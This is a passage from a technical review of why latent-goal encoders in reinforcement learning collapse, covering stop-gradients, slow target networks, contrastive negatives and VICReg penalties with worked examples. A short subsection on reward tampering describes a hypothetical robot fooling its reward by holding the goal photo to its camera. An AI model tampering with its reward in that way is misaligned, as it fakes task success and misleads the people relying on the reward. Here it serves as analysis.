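A slowly updated or periodically refreshed copy of the encoder keeps the reward steadier from one update to the next. *Learning Macroscopic Dynamics without Reconstructing Microscopic States* (2026) is about physical simulation, not reinforcement learning, but it uses such a copy to stop the embeddings from shrinking. It holds the copy fixed for a full pass over the data, then refreshes it and trains the predictor separately. In reinforcement learning, a changing encoder makes stored rewards out of date, so the agent has to recompute them. Nair and colleagues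 do this each time they draw an old transition for training.

Training in two stages removes the feedback from control to the encoder, but the encoder then cannot adapt to what the policy later discovers. Yarats and colleagues kept the autoencoder and control losses separate and varied how often they updated the encoder, from never after pretraining to after every policy update. More frequent updates produced better agents, but even the best performed worse than an agent given the true state.

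Schwarzer and colleagues measured a similar drop in performance in their Atari experiments, where the final reward was the game score. The table gives the median human-normalised score for each treatment of the pretrained encoder.

| Treatment of the encoder | Median score |
|---|---|
| No pretraining | 0.343 |
| Pretrained, then trained at the normal rate | 0.429 |
| Pretrained, then frozen | 0.499 |
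| Pretrained, then trained at a much lower rate | 0.679 |

Freezing the pretrained encoder worked better than training it without restriction, which may have disrupted its representation, but training it slowly worked best. Letting the encoder change is acceptable when the reward is a game score, but with a latent-distance reward it would bring back the feedback described above.

Freezing an encoder also preserves any faults it already has. *GORDON* (2026) pretrains an encoder and rewards a robot for approaching the average embedding of the final frames of its demonstrations. *GORDON* notes that several states can lie close to this goal and still fail the task, so it also trains a small classifier on the frozen embeddings to recognise success. The classifier can use differences between states that barely affect their distance to the goal, but not differences that the encoder has discarded.

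### Comparison with reward tampering

In reward tampering, an agent interferes with the process that computes its reward instead of doing its task. For example, a robot might hold the goal photograph in front of its camera. A control loss that collapses the encoder has a similar effect, since it changes the measure of success without moving the cup or the block.

In this kind of collapse, gradient descent changes the encoder during training. The agent need not know that it has an encoder, predict what an update will do, or act to cause the collapse. Even when the policy narrows the training data, ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action for rewards that follow in the same episode, not for its effect on later versions of the encoder.

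These problems need different remedies. Freezing the encoder prevents further collapse, but the robot with the photograph could still fool it. Guarding the camera would stop that robot, but it wouldn't stop a gradient from pulling the two embeddings together.

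## Why do stop-gradients and slow target networks usually prevent collapse?

A constant encoder minimises the self-predictive loss, with or without a stop-gradient or target network. Yet several widely used methods rely on these two devices, add no term that pushes embeddings apart, and usually learn an encoder that distinguishes between inputs. Both devices change the update rather than the loss, so that gradient descent moves the prediction towards the target but not the target towards the prediction.

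### BYOL, SimSiam and SPR

Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, introduced BYOL, which learns from photographs without labels. It makes two altered views of each photograph, for example by cropping it and changing its colours, and learns to predict the embedding of one view from the other. Each training step has four parts:

1. The online network encodes one view and passes the result through a predictor.
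2. The target network, a slow copy of the online network without the predictor, encodes the other view.
3. The loss is the squared distance between the prediction and the target, after scaling both to length 1. Its gradient updates only the online network.
4. The target weights $\xi$ move slightly towards the online weights $\theta$, by the rule $\xi \leftarrow \tau\xi + (1-\tau)\theta$. The number $\tau$ starts at 0.996 and rises to 1 during training.

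The idea grew out of an experiment with a target that could not collapse. Grill and colleagues trained a network to predict the outputs of a second network with fixed random weights. They then froze the trained network and fitted a linear classifier to its embeddings of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The classifier was right 18.8% of the time, against 1.4% with the random network's embeddings. BYOL repeats this improvement continuously by letting the target follow the online network, and reached 74.3%.

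*Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020) introduced SimSiam, a method without a slow target network. The same encoder processes both views, and a stop-gradient treats the target embedding as a constant. SimSiam reached 67.7% accuracy on the ImageNet test. When only the stop-gradient was removed, the loss quickly reached its lowest possible value, the outputs stopped varying between images, and accuracy fell to 0.1%, the level of random guessing.

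Removing the predictor also cut accuracy to 0.1%. In SimSiam each view predicts the other, so every embedding serves once as a prediction and once as a target. Without a predictor, holding the targets constant exactly halves the gradient but leaves its direction unchanged, so the stop-gradient does nothing to prevent collapse. *Understanding self-supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs* (2021) similarly proves that the weights of a linear network without a predictor shrink to zero with or without a stop-gradient.

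SPR (self-predictive representations) applies the idea to reinforcement learning, with the embedding of a later observation as the target. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) lists it as a method with a cosine loss and a slow target network. SPR's encoder also learns from the value loss, so its success does not show that a slow target network alone prevents collapse. In Schwarzer and colleagues' Atari experiments, encoders trained only on self-prediction showed signs of collapse despite their slow target.

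### One update in the corridor

The slippery corridor, where half of all steps to the right fail, shows what a stop-gradient does to the single weight $a$ of the encoder $f(x) = ax$. The robot starts equally often from each of positions 0 to 3, and the predictor adds a number $p$ to the embedding. If the robot moves from $x$ to $x'$, the prediction error is

$$e = (ax + p) - ax'.$$

The error is $p - a$ after a successful step and $p$ after a failed one, so the best predictor is $p = a/2$. The error is then $-a/2$ or $+a/2$ with equal frequency at every position.

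The ordinary gradient includes the effect of $a$ on both the prediction and the target. The derivative of the mean squared error with respect to $a$ is the average of $2e(x - x')$, which is $a/2$. This is positive whenever $a$ is positive, so gradient descent keeps shrinking the embeddings.

With a stop-gradient, the derivative with respect to $a$ is taken only through the prediction, so it equals the average of $2ex$. The positive and negative errors cancel at every position, so this average is zero and $a$ doesn't change. Shrinking the encoder would still reduce the loss, but the update leaves out the gradient through the target that would shrink it.

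The cancellation depends on the predictor being accurate. If $p$ is 0.1 too high, every error rises by 0.1. The average starting position is 1.5, so the derivative becomes $2 \times 0.1 \times 1.5 = 0.3$, and gradient descent shrinks $a$. If $p$ is 0.1 too low, $a$ grows. A predictor that lags behind the encoder can therefore make the embeddings either shrink or grow.

Grill and colleagues suspect that BYOL's slow target mainly keeps the predictor close to optimal, because a slowly changing target is easier to follow. Later evidence fits this. They first reported that BYOL reached only 0.3% accuracy without the moving-average target, but Chen and He note that a revised version reached 66.9% without it when the predictor's learning rate was ten times higher.

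Grill and colleagues also offer a hypothesis for why BYOL should move away from a constant encoder. With an optimal predictor, the loss equals the variance that remains in the target once the online embedding is known. Discarding information from the online embedding can't reduce that variance, so minimizing the loss doesn't favor a constant online network while the target still varies. The hypothesis doesn't cover what happens once the target has stopped varying.

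### A quantity that training conserves

Tang and colleagues turned this reasoning into a theorem for reinforcement learning. They consider an environment with finitely many states and a fixed policy. The matrix $\Phi$ has one row for each state, containing its embedding, and one column for each of the $k$ embedding dimensions. Training can adjust every entry separately. A $k \times k$ matrix $P$ predicts the next embedding, so that for a move from state $x$ to state $y$ the loss is

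$$L(\Phi, P) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \phi(x)P - \phi(y) \rVert^2,$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the row of $\Phi$ for state $x$.

Their result needs two conditions. The predictor $P$ must be optimal for the current encoder at every moment, and no gradient may flow through the target $\phi(y)$. Theorem 1 states that if the encoder then follows its gradient continuously, in infinitely small steps, the matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$ never changes. The proof is short:

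1. Write $A = \Phi P$ for the predictions and $G$ for the derivative of the loss with respect to $A$. Because $P$ is optimal, the derivative with respect to $P$ is zero, which means $\Phi^\top G = 0$.
2. Because the target is constant, the encoder affects the loss only through $A$. Its rate of change is therefore $\dot\Phi = -GP^\top$.
3. Multiplying by $\Phi^\top$ gives $\Phi^\top\dot\Phi = -\Phi^\top G P^\top = 0$. The rate of change of $\Phi^\top\Phi$ is this matrix plus its transpose, so it is zero too.

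The diagonal of $\Phi^\top\Phi$ holds the squared length of each column, and the other entries measure the overlap between columns. Training can therefore rotate the columns together, but it cannot shrink them or turn one towards another. Two embedding dimensions that start out different can't become copies of each other.

Tang and colleagues tested both conditions, a stop-gradient on the target and an optimal predictor, in 100 random environments with two-dimensional embeddings. The two columns of the embedding matrix started with a cosine similarity of zero. The similarity stayed near zero when both conditions held, but the columns began to align when Tang and colleagues let the gradient flow through the target or added noise to the optimal predictor.

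The theorem does not say where the columns rotate to. For that, Tang and colleagues add three assumptions: all states are equally common in the data, the columns start at right angles with length 1, and the transition matrix $T$ is symmetric. The entry of $T$ in row $x$ and column $y$ is the probability of moving from $x$ to $y$, so symmetry means that each move is as likely as its reverse. Under these assumptions, training never decreases

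$$F(\Phi) = \operatorname{Tr}\left[(\Phi^\top T \Phi)^\top(\Phi^\top T \Phi)\right].$$

This objective is largest when the columns span the $k$ eigenvectors of $T$ whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value. Each eigenvector is a feature of the state whose expected value after one step is its current value times the eigenvalue. A feature with an eigenvalue near 1 barely changes from step to step, and one with an eigenvalue near −1 keeps switching sign. Self-prediction therefore tends to keep the features that are easiest to predict.

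### Two states with the same embedding

Tang and colleagues include a two-state example that reveals a gap in this protection. Its transition matrix is

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix},$$

so the agent usually switches state. One eigenvector, with eigenvalue 1, has the same value in both states. The other, with eigenvalue −0.8, has opposite values.

Suppose the embedding has one dimension. The single column then has length 1, and two encoders are of interest:

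| Encoder | Embeddings of the two states | Objective $F$ | Distance between the states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant eigenvector | 0.71 and 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternating eigenvector | 0.71 and −0.71 | 0.64 | 1.41 |

The constant encoder maximises the objective. It also satisfies Theorem 1, because the column keeps its length of 1. But it maps both states to the same point, so if either state is the goal, the other is at distance zero and passes any positive success threshold. Tang and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from their equations.

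Which encoder training reaches depends on the starting point. In this example the best predictor is $p = 0.1 + 1.8\,\phi_1\phi_2$, where $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are the two embeddings. Training makes the embeddings equal if $p$ is positive and drives them to opposite values if it is negative. Complete collapse therefore follows from any start where the embeddings have the same sign, and from a few where they have opposite signs but one is close to zero. If the starting direction is chosen uniformly at random, the chance of collapse is about 54%.

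Tang and colleagues seem to be mistaken about where an encoder that starts near the alternating eigenvector ends up. They claim that it ends at one of four other points, where $p = 0$. But the objective is zero at those points and about 0.64 at the start, and they prove that the objective can never fall. The encoder must therefore move to the alternating eigenvector itself.

$\Phi^\top\Phi$ does not subtract the average embedding, so a column with the same value in every state counts as much as one that varies. Slow feature analysis excludes constant nonzero outputs by requiring every output to have zero mean. In the linear model of Tang and colleagues, the constant feature is always a strong candidate to be learned. The rows of any transition matrix sum to 1, so the constant feature is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, and no eigenvalue is larger in absolute value.

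More dimensions strengthen the guarantee against collapse, but it remains limited. A matrix with fewer than $k$ different rows can't have $k$ independent columns, so if the $k$ columns start out independent, Theorem 1 guarantees at least $k$ different embeddings. This rules out complete collapse for any $k$ above 1, but with 50 dimensions and a million states, it guarantees only 50 different embeddings.

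The corridor shows how this can affect a goal. Let the robot step left or right with equal probability, and stay put when it hits a wall. The largest eigenvalues in absolute value are 1, for the constant feature, and 0.81 and −0.81, for the following two:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0 | −0.37 | −0.60 |
| Eigenvalue −0.81 | 0.20 | −0.51 | 0.63 | −0.51 | 0.20 |

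A two-dimensional embedding can hold only the constant feature and one of these. Both choices give the same maximum of the objective, and training can approach either one, depending on where it starts. The feature with eigenvalue 0.81 keeps all five positions distinct and in order. The other gives position 0 the same embedding as the goal at position 4, even though the two columns are still orthogonal.

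### Actions, partial observation and moving averages

Tang and colleagues' main analysis leaves out the action, but a planner needs a predictor that takes the action as an input. Ni and colleagues prove a similar theorem for a setting closer to practice, with a linear predictor that does take the action as an input. Their linear encoder reads a fixed number of recent observations and actions, so the theorem also covers tasks in which one observation does not reveal the full state. The target may come from either the current encoder with a stop-gradient or a moving average of the encoder's weights. In both cases, if the predictor has reached a stationary point of the loss, $W^\top W$ keeps its initial value under continuous-time training, where $W$ is the encoder's weight matrix.

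In experiments on a car that must climb a hill and on a partially observed task, with 100 runs each, the similarity between the two columns of weights stayed several orders of magnitude smaller with either kind of stopped target than with the ordinary gradient.

This theorem guarantees that the weights don't collapse, which is weaker than guaranteeing that the embeddings don't. The two guarantees are equivalent in Tang and colleagues' model because every state has its own row of weights. In a linear encoder that reads observations, the columns of the weight matrix can remain independent while they rotate towards inputs that hardly vary, such as a static background. Different states would then have nearly equal embeddings even though the theorem still held.

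Ni and colleagues also consider environments with random outcomes, such as the slippery floor. With a stop-gradient, the loss has stationary points where the predictor gives the correct expected embedding. With the ordinary gradient, such points are not guaranteed to exist.

Which features survive also depends on the action. Khetarpal, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning*, compare a single predictor that ignores the action with a separate predictor for each action. Both conserve $\Phi^\top\Phi$ if the columns start at right angles with length 1. Under stronger assumptions, including a policy that picks all actions equally often and transition matrices that share their eigenvectors, the two objectives rank features differently:

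- The single predictor averages a feature's eigenvalue over the actions and then squares it.
- The separate predictors square the eigenvalue for each action and then average.

The second score equals the first plus the variance of the eigenvalue between actions, so it favours features that respond differently to different actions.

For example, suppose one action flips a lamp and another leaves it alone. The feature "on or off" has eigenvalue −1 under the first action and 1 under the second. It scores 0 with the single predictor, because a random action makes the lamp's next state unpredictable, but 1, the highest possible score, with the separate predictors. The constant feature also scores 1 under both schemes, so a one-dimensional embedding can still omit the lamp's state. A two-dimensional embedding that maximizes the action-conditional objective includes both features.

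Khetarpal and colleagues also tried an objective that keeps only the variance between actions. The constant feature then scores 0, which removes its advantage. But this objective also discards features that predict future reward regardless of the action, and they found it a poor basis for reinforcement learning. In their experiments, the objective that conditions on the action worked better overall than the other two.

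### Updates without an objective

Grill and colleagues suspected that BYOL's updates do not descend any loss. Ponce, Terver and colleagues (2025) proved in *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* that, with either stop-gradients or moving averages, the updates are in general not the gradient of any smooth function. Their proof assumes a squared error with weight decay (a penalty that pulls weights towards zero) and smooth networks with a linear last layer.

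The corridor makes the reason visible. With a stop-gradient, the update follows two derivatives, one for the encoder weight $a$ and one for the predictor $p$:

$$G_a = 3p - 1.5a, \qquad G_p = 2p - a.$$

If $G_a$ and $G_p$ were partial derivatives of a single function, the derivative of $G_a$ with respect to $p$ would equal the derivative of $G_p$ with respect to $a$, because the order of differentiation does not matter. Here these two derivatives are 3 and −1. With the ordinary gradient, $G_a$ is $a - p$, and both are −1.

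Training therefore need not settle at a minimum of the original loss, where the constant encoder lies. Ponce and colleagues show that the updates, if they converge, generally converge to something other than this minimum. They do not prove convergence. They trained V-JEPA, a JEPA for video, for 300,000 steps with each method, and the weights were still changing at the end. Classification accuracy rose at first, then fell late in training with the stop-gradient and levelled off with the moving average.

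The training loss is therefore a poor measure of the encoder's quality. In the V-JEPA run with the stop-gradient, the loss reached its lowest value early. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a network that learns embeddings for handwritten digits and their labels. Without a stop-gradient, the loss fell to extremely low values while the distances between label embeddings shrank towards zero. With a stop-gradient, the loss stayed higher and the distances levelled off.

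Ponce and colleagues' linear analysis is less reassuring than their general result. Without a stop-gradient or a moving-average target, the encoder always shrinks to zero. With either one, non-zero resting points are generally stable, so an encoder that starts close enough to such a point will converge to it. But zero is still a resting point, and in 10,000 simulations with random settings and a single number as input, 18.0% of runs with a stop-gradient and 7.2% with a moving average ended there.

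Strong weight decay can make zero the only option. If $x$ and $y$ are the two views, each a single number, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay, a non-zero resting point exists only when

$$\mathbb{E}[xy]^2 \geq 4\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[x^2].$$

In one of their examples, $\mathbb{E}[xy] = 2$ and $\mathbb{E}[x^2] = 3$, so any weight decay $\lambda$ above one third leaves only the collapsed encoder. This case is outside Tang and colleagues' conservation result, which assumes no weight decay.

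### Assumptions that deep networks break

Deep networks violate nearly every condition of these theorems. They use the same weights to embed every state, so an update that improves one state's embedding also changes many others. A network cannot rotate the columns of $\Phi$ freely, and the proofs do not rule out its mapping two similar-looking images to the same embedding.

Real predictors are never exactly optimal, but Tang and colleagues suggest that they may come close, since a predictor is often much smaller than its encoder and can learn faster. In their simulations, more noise in the predictor produced more collapse. So did larger learning rates, because the conservation law holds exactly only for infinitely small steps.

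Many environments are not symmetric. For example, a dropped cup doesn't jump back onto the table. Without symmetry, the columns still stay independent, but the objective may fall during training. In a three-state example from Tang and colleagues, it hardly improved on its starting value. Training two encoders together, one to predict forwards in time and the other backwards, solved the problem in that example. On 30 tasks in a 3D environment, this version performed about as well overall as ordinary self-prediction.

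The proofs leave out the other losses that most agents add, such as those for the policy and value function. Ni and colleagues tested deep networks with such losses on simulated robots. Their 50-dimensional encoder started with full rank, but the rank fell sharply and the agents earned less reward when the gradient could flow through the target. Both kinds of target that block the gradient reduced the damage. The agents received numerical state measurements, so the experiment doesn't cover camera images, where latent goals are most useful.

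On 20 grid-world tasks with partial observation and rare rewards, a moving-average target preserved the rank. A stop-gradient on the current encoder lost some rank, but less than the ordinary gradient did. Ni and colleagues' theorem does not distinguish between these two targets, so it cannot explain the difference. A moving average does not always preserve the rank, however. In *The Sense Paradigm for World Models*, a world model trained with one still ended up with a low rank.

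## What do negative examples keep apart?

Stop-gradients change only the path of training, so a constant encoder still minimizes the loss. Contrastive losses change the minimum itself, so a constant encoder no longer reaches it. They use pairs of related observations, such as a state and a later state from the same trajectory, and train the encoder to pick out each observation's partner from a set that also includes the other observations' partners, which are called negatives.

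### The loss of a constant encoder

The most common contrastive loss is InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) introduced in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. Take a batch of $B$ pairs $(o_b, o_b^+)$ and score observation $b$ against candidate $k$ by their negative distance, $s_{bk} = -\lVert f(o_b) - f(o_k^+) \rVert$. The loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \log \frac{e^{s_{bb}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{B} e^{s_{bk}}}.$$

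The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right partner. A constant encoder gives all $B$ candidates the same score, so each gets probability $1/B$ and the loss is $\log B$, the loss of a uniform guess. For a batch of 256, that is about 5.5. The same encoder has a self-predictive loss of zero, the best possible value.

Let an encoder's margin $m$ be the average distance to all candidates minus the average distance to the true partner, so that it is positive when true partners are closer together than average candidates. Because the logarithm is concave, $L \geq \log B - m$, so an encoder needs a positive margin to beat the uniform guess, whose loss is $\log B$. A positive margin isn't always enough, since a few badly misplaced pairs can raise the loss by more than the others lower it if the embeddings are widely spread. But *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* proves that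 it is enough once the embeddings are shrunk far enough towards a point, because the loss is then close to $\log B - m$. So if any encoder has a positive margin, no constant encoder is even a local minimum.

In the corridor with $f(x) = ax$, suppose a batch holds two pairs, one from position 0 to 1 and one from position 3 to 4. The loss is 0.69 at $a = 0$, 0.60 at $a = 0.1$ and 0.18 at $a = 1$. Gradient descent on this loss therefore increases $a$, whereas gradient descent on the self-predictive loss on the slippery floor shrinks it.

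An exactly constant encoder can still get stuck. If the score is an inner product, for example, the gradient is zero because all candidates have the same embedding and their contributions cancel. Randomly initialised networks don't start out constant, and a collapsed contrastive run would be easy to spot because its loss would stay at $\log B$.

### What the distance measures

Van den Oord and colleagues also derive the best possible score. For an observation $x$, one candidate comes from $p(y \mid x)$, the distribution of its true partners, and the others come from $p(y)$, the distribution over all the data. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a given candidate is the true partner is proportional to $p(y \mid x)/p(y)$. The ideal score is therefore

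$$s^*(x, y) = \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ can be any function of $x$, because it cancels in the fraction above.

If partners are later states of the same trajectory, a short distance means that $y$ follows $x$ more often than it appears in the data overall. The distance therefore depends on how common the goal is, and it doesn't measure the number of steps. Suppose a robot's charging dock and a broom cupboard each make up 20% of the states that follow its current one. If the dock makes up 20% of all the data and the cupboard 1%, their log ratios are 0 and about 3. The cupboard looks much closer, although the robot is equally likely to reach either, so a single success threshold would mean different things for the two goals.

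If $x$ includes the action, the free term $c(x)$ can differ between actions. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) therefore warns that the scores of different actions are not directly comparable, and derives a correction. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead reverses the matching by training its model to pick the right state and action for each goal. The free term then depends only on the goal and doesn't affect which action scores highest.

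These results assume a score that can take any form. A Euclidean distance is the same in both directions, so it can't represent asymmetries such as a cup falling off a table more often than it gets back onto it.

InfoNCE also gives a lower bound on mutual information, which measures how much one observation reveals about the other, and many researchers credited its success to this. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) disputes that explanation. Several contrastive losses learned representations about equally well whether or not they estimated mutual information accurately, which suggests that the density ratio is the useful part.

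### Contrastive methods in control

The main methods differ in what they count as a related pair and where they get their negatives.

| Method | Related pair | Negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Time-contrastive networks (2018) | Two camera views of one moment | Frames from other times |
| Contrastive structured world models (2019) | Predicted and actual next state | Random states from the data |
| CURL (2020) | Two altered versions of one frame | Other frames in the batch |
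| ATC (2020) | Altered frames that are close in time | Other frames in the batch |
| Contrastive reinforcement learning (2022) | A state and action, and a later state | Random states from the data |

CURL and ATC use the contrastive loss only to train the encoder, and a separate algorithm learns the task. CURL's distance is a poor guide to a goal because of how CURL chooses its pairs. With ideal training, the density ratio is high only for versions of the same frame, so a frame one step away can score as badly as one a hundred steps away. Negatives also turned out not to be essential for training the encoder. Echchahed and Castro report that BarlowRL, which uses no negatives, outperformed CURL on Atari games with limited data, and that the self-predictive method SPR did better than BarlowRL.

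Contrastive structured world models add a hinge term, $\max(0, \gamma - d)$, to the prediction error, where $d$ is the distance to a random state. A constant encoder makes $d$ zero, so it incurs the full penalty $\gamma$. Unlike InfoNCE, the hinge sets an absolute scale, which makes a success threshold easier to choose, but it stops pushing negatives away once they are beyond the margin. Some latent world models still use negatives; *Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models*, for example, combines them with a Gaussian regulariser.

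Contrastive reinforcement learning makes the contrastive score itself the value function. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, use one encoder $\phi(s, a)$ for the state and action and another, $\psi(g)$, for the goal. They train the inner product $\phi(s,a)^\top \psi(g)$ to distinguish states that the agent later reached from random ones. Their loss judges each pair separately, which removes the free term, and at its optimum

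$$e^{\phi(s,a)^\top \psi(g)} = \frac{Q_g(s,a)}{p(g)}.$$

Here $Q_g(s,a)$ is the discounted probability density of reaching $g$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Since $p(g)$ is the same for every action, the policy can choose the action with the highest score. This choice is still approximate, because the probability describes the agent's average behaviour across all the goals it pursued, not its behaviour when pursuing $g$.

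Eysenbach and colleagues compared this agent with others on simulated navigation and robot-arm tasks, using five random seeds. On two image-based tasks, pushing a puck and moving an object between bins, it learned while none of the standard goal-reaching baselines made progress. It also outperformed an agent with a CURL-style auxiliary loss on every image task in that comparison. When trained on fixed recordings of a simulated ant in a maze, it beat all baselines on five of six tasks. In the two largest mazes it scored 48.6 and 54.1, against 39.6 and 47.5 for the strongest baseline.

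This line of research is the most active of the five. *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned RL Algorithms and Research* (2024) replaced the inner product with a Euclidean distance and trained the matching in both directions. Direction-conditioned policies build on that software. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes other extensions. One learns from the next state's estimate, so it can combine parts of different trajectories, and others use distances that need not be symmetric. Some work, such as *ViSA* (2026), still uses the inner product.

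A contrastive score of this kind ranks actions but is not usually the test of whether the agent has succeeded. For instance, the direction-conditioned agent succeeds when known coordinates, such as an object's position, fall within a goal region. If its encoders collapsed, every action would score the same and the agent would perform badly, but its failures would not be counted as successes.

### Recognising the episode instead of the state

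Negatives prevent complete collapse, but the encoder only has to keep enough information to identify the right partners. If each episode has its own wallpaper and every negative comes from another episode, the wallpaper-only encoder that satisfies self-prediction can also identify every partner and bring the loss close to zero, as long as it places the embeddings of different wallpapers far apart.

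Ziarko, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) found this failure in *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning*. They trained encoders on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a maze. Each trajectory had a different wall layout. The model identified partners with close to 100% accuracy, but its embeddings formed a tight cluster for each maze, and latent distance correlated poorly with the number of steps left in the trajectory.

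Their remedy is to include several pairs from each trajectory in a batch, so that some negatives share the same walls. If $X$ is a state, $X_+$ a later one and $C$ the fixed context, an idealised version, where all negatives share the context, maximises a lower bound on

$$I(X; X_+ \mid C) = I(X; X_+) - I(X_+; C),$$

where $I$ is mutual information. The equation holds when each state reveals the whole context, as it does in Sokoban. The subtracted term removes the benefit of encoding the walls. On five puzzles, the method was always among the best and did strictly better than the alternatives on two. It solved every test position of the Rubik's Cube without search by moving to whichever neighbouring state was closest to the goal, although solutions averaged about 400 moves.

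Ignoring the walls was acceptable because the planner already had the rules and the result of every move. A latent world model has to predict those results from the embedding, and if the embedding left out the walls, the model could not predict when a wall would block the player.

Speech recordings show a similar effect. Van den Oord and colleagues trained encoders on 251 speakers and tested how well a linear classifier could identify the speech sound from the embedding. Accuracy was 57.3% when negatives came only from other recordings by a mixture of speakers. It rose to 64.6% when negatives could also come from the current recording, and was 65.2% when all of them did. This may be because, without negatives from the same recording, the encoder could find the right partner largely by recognising the voice.

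### Negatives from the same trajectory

In *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, Gulati and Nemenman (2026) isolated the choice of negatives by keeping the InfoNCE loss and drawing negatives either from other trajectories at the same time step or from other times in the same trajectory. One dataset showed a dot moving at random for 17 frames of 28 by 28 pixels. The other contained real 60-frame videos of a swinging pendulum, 1,000 for training and 200 for testing. They used a different architecture for each dataset.

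They added random noise to every pixel and varied how long it lasted, from noise that changed in every frame to noise that stayed fixed throughout a trajectory but differed between trajectories. They then froze the encoder and trained a simple model, called a probe, to recover the dot's position or the pendulum's angle from the embedding.

With negatives from other trajectories, the encoder handled changing noise about as well as one trained directly on the true positions or angles. But with fixed noise, the probe's error rose towards that of random guessing as the noise grew stronger. Using negatives from the same trajectory prevented this on both datasets, keeping the error close to that of direct training.

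A low probe error does not guarantee useful latent distances, so plots of a two-dimensional pendulum embedding are more direct evidence. With fixed noise, the embeddings formed one cluster per trajectory when negatives came from other trajectories, and a ring ordered by angle when negatives came from the same trajectory. Gulati and Nemenman did not test planning.

Some errors remained when the noise changed at an intermediate rate, and for the moving dot, the error peaked when the noise persisted for about as long as the trajectory. Longer trajectories lowered this peak but never eliminated it, and they did not help when negatives came from other trajectories. The dot results are a best case because the researchers trained 50 models with different settings for each of 351 conditions and reported the lowest probe error. Selecting that model requires knowing the dot's true positions. The five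 best models in each condition showed the same pattern.

Negatives from the same trajectory give the encoder no reason to keep information that stays fixed within an episode, even if a goal depends on it. For example, an encoder trained this way could lose the colour of the house that a taxi passenger asked for. A trajectory must also cover enough different states. If the robot never leaves position 0, all its negatives look the same as the true partner.

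### False negatives and small batches

Random negatives sometimes show a state that should count as close to the true partner. For example, images from two episodes may show the same puck position under different lighting. If no trajectory in the data links the two images, the loss pushes them apart. These false negatives cause real successes to be missed, unlike collapse, which produces false successes.

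Drawing negatives from the same trajectory can make this worse, because the agent may return to an earlier state. Gulati and Nemenman warn that if a recording covers more than one period of a repeating motion, the loss may push apart physically identical configurations. Motion-guided negatives reduce the problem by penalising a candidate less when its motion is similar to that of the true outcome.

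Batch size determines how strongly the loss penalizes partial collapse. Suppose an encoder divides states into 100 equally common groups, with partners always in the same group. All states in a group share one embedding, far from those of other groups. In a batch of two pairs, the single negative falls in the same group as the positive pair 1% of the time, so the average loss is only 0.007. Separating the states within each group could reduce the loss by at most that much. In a batch of 1,001 pairs, about ten negatives fall in that group, and the average loss is about 2.35. Van den Oord and colleagues prove that the ideal score does not depend on the number of negatives, so a small batch leaves the target unchanged but only weakly penalizes missing its finer distinctions. Echchahed and Castro note that larger batches do not fully solve the problem, because the number of samples needed can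 grow exponentially with the input dimension and the encoder learns little from negatives that are too easy.

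## Do variance and distribution penalties guarantee a usable goal space?

A contrastive loss pushes particular pairs of embeddings apart. Variance and distribution penalties measure how a whole batch of embeddings is spread out and raise the loss if the spread is too small or has the wrong shape. With enough weight on the penalty, a constant encoder no longer minimises the total loss, and training needs no negatives, stop-gradient or target network.

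### VICReg's variance and covariance terms

Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, trained an image encoder on pairs of altered views of the same photograph, as BYOL does. Their loss has an invariance term, which is the squared distance between the embeddings of the two views, and two penalties. For a batch $Z$ of embeddings with $d$ dimensions, the variance and covariance terms are

$$v(Z) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \max\left(0,\ 1 - \sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(z^j) + \epsilon}\right), \qquad c(Z) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i \neq j} [C(Z)]_{ij}^2.$$

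Here $z^j$ holds the values of dimension $j$ across the batch, $C(Z)$ is the covariance matrix, and $\epsilon$ is a constant, 0.0001. The table gives both terms, calculated without $\epsilon$, for a batch of four observations with two-dimensional embeddings.

| Encoder | Embeddings | $v$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | (0, 0) four times | 1 | 0 |
| Small square | (±0.1, ±0.1) | 0.88 | 0 |
| Duplicate | (−1, −1) twice, (1, 1) twice | 0 | 1.78 |
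| Square | (±1, ±1) | 0 | 0 |
| Curve | (−1.5, 1), (−0.5, −1), (0.5, −1), (1.5, 1) | 0 | 0 |

The variance term penalises constant and shrunken embeddings. The covariance term penalises the duplicate encoder, whose second dimension copies its first. That term alone would not prevent complete collapse, because it is zero for a constant encoder. It also detects only linear relationships. In the curve, the second dimension is the first squared, minus 1.25, so it adds no information, yet both terms are zero.

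Bardes and colleagues stress that the variance term must use the standard deviation, and the slippery corridor shows why. With the best predictor, the encoder $f(x) = ax$ has a self-predictive loss of $0.25a^2$, and its embeddings of positions 0 to 3 have variance $1.25a^2$. If the penalty used the variance, with weight $\mu$, the total loss for small $a$ would be $0.25a^2 + \mu(1 - 1.25a^2)$, and the constant encoder would remain the minimum for any $\mu$ below 0.2. With the standard deviation, the total is $0.25a^2 + \mu(1 - 1.12a)$, which falls as $a$ rises from zero for any positive $\mu$.

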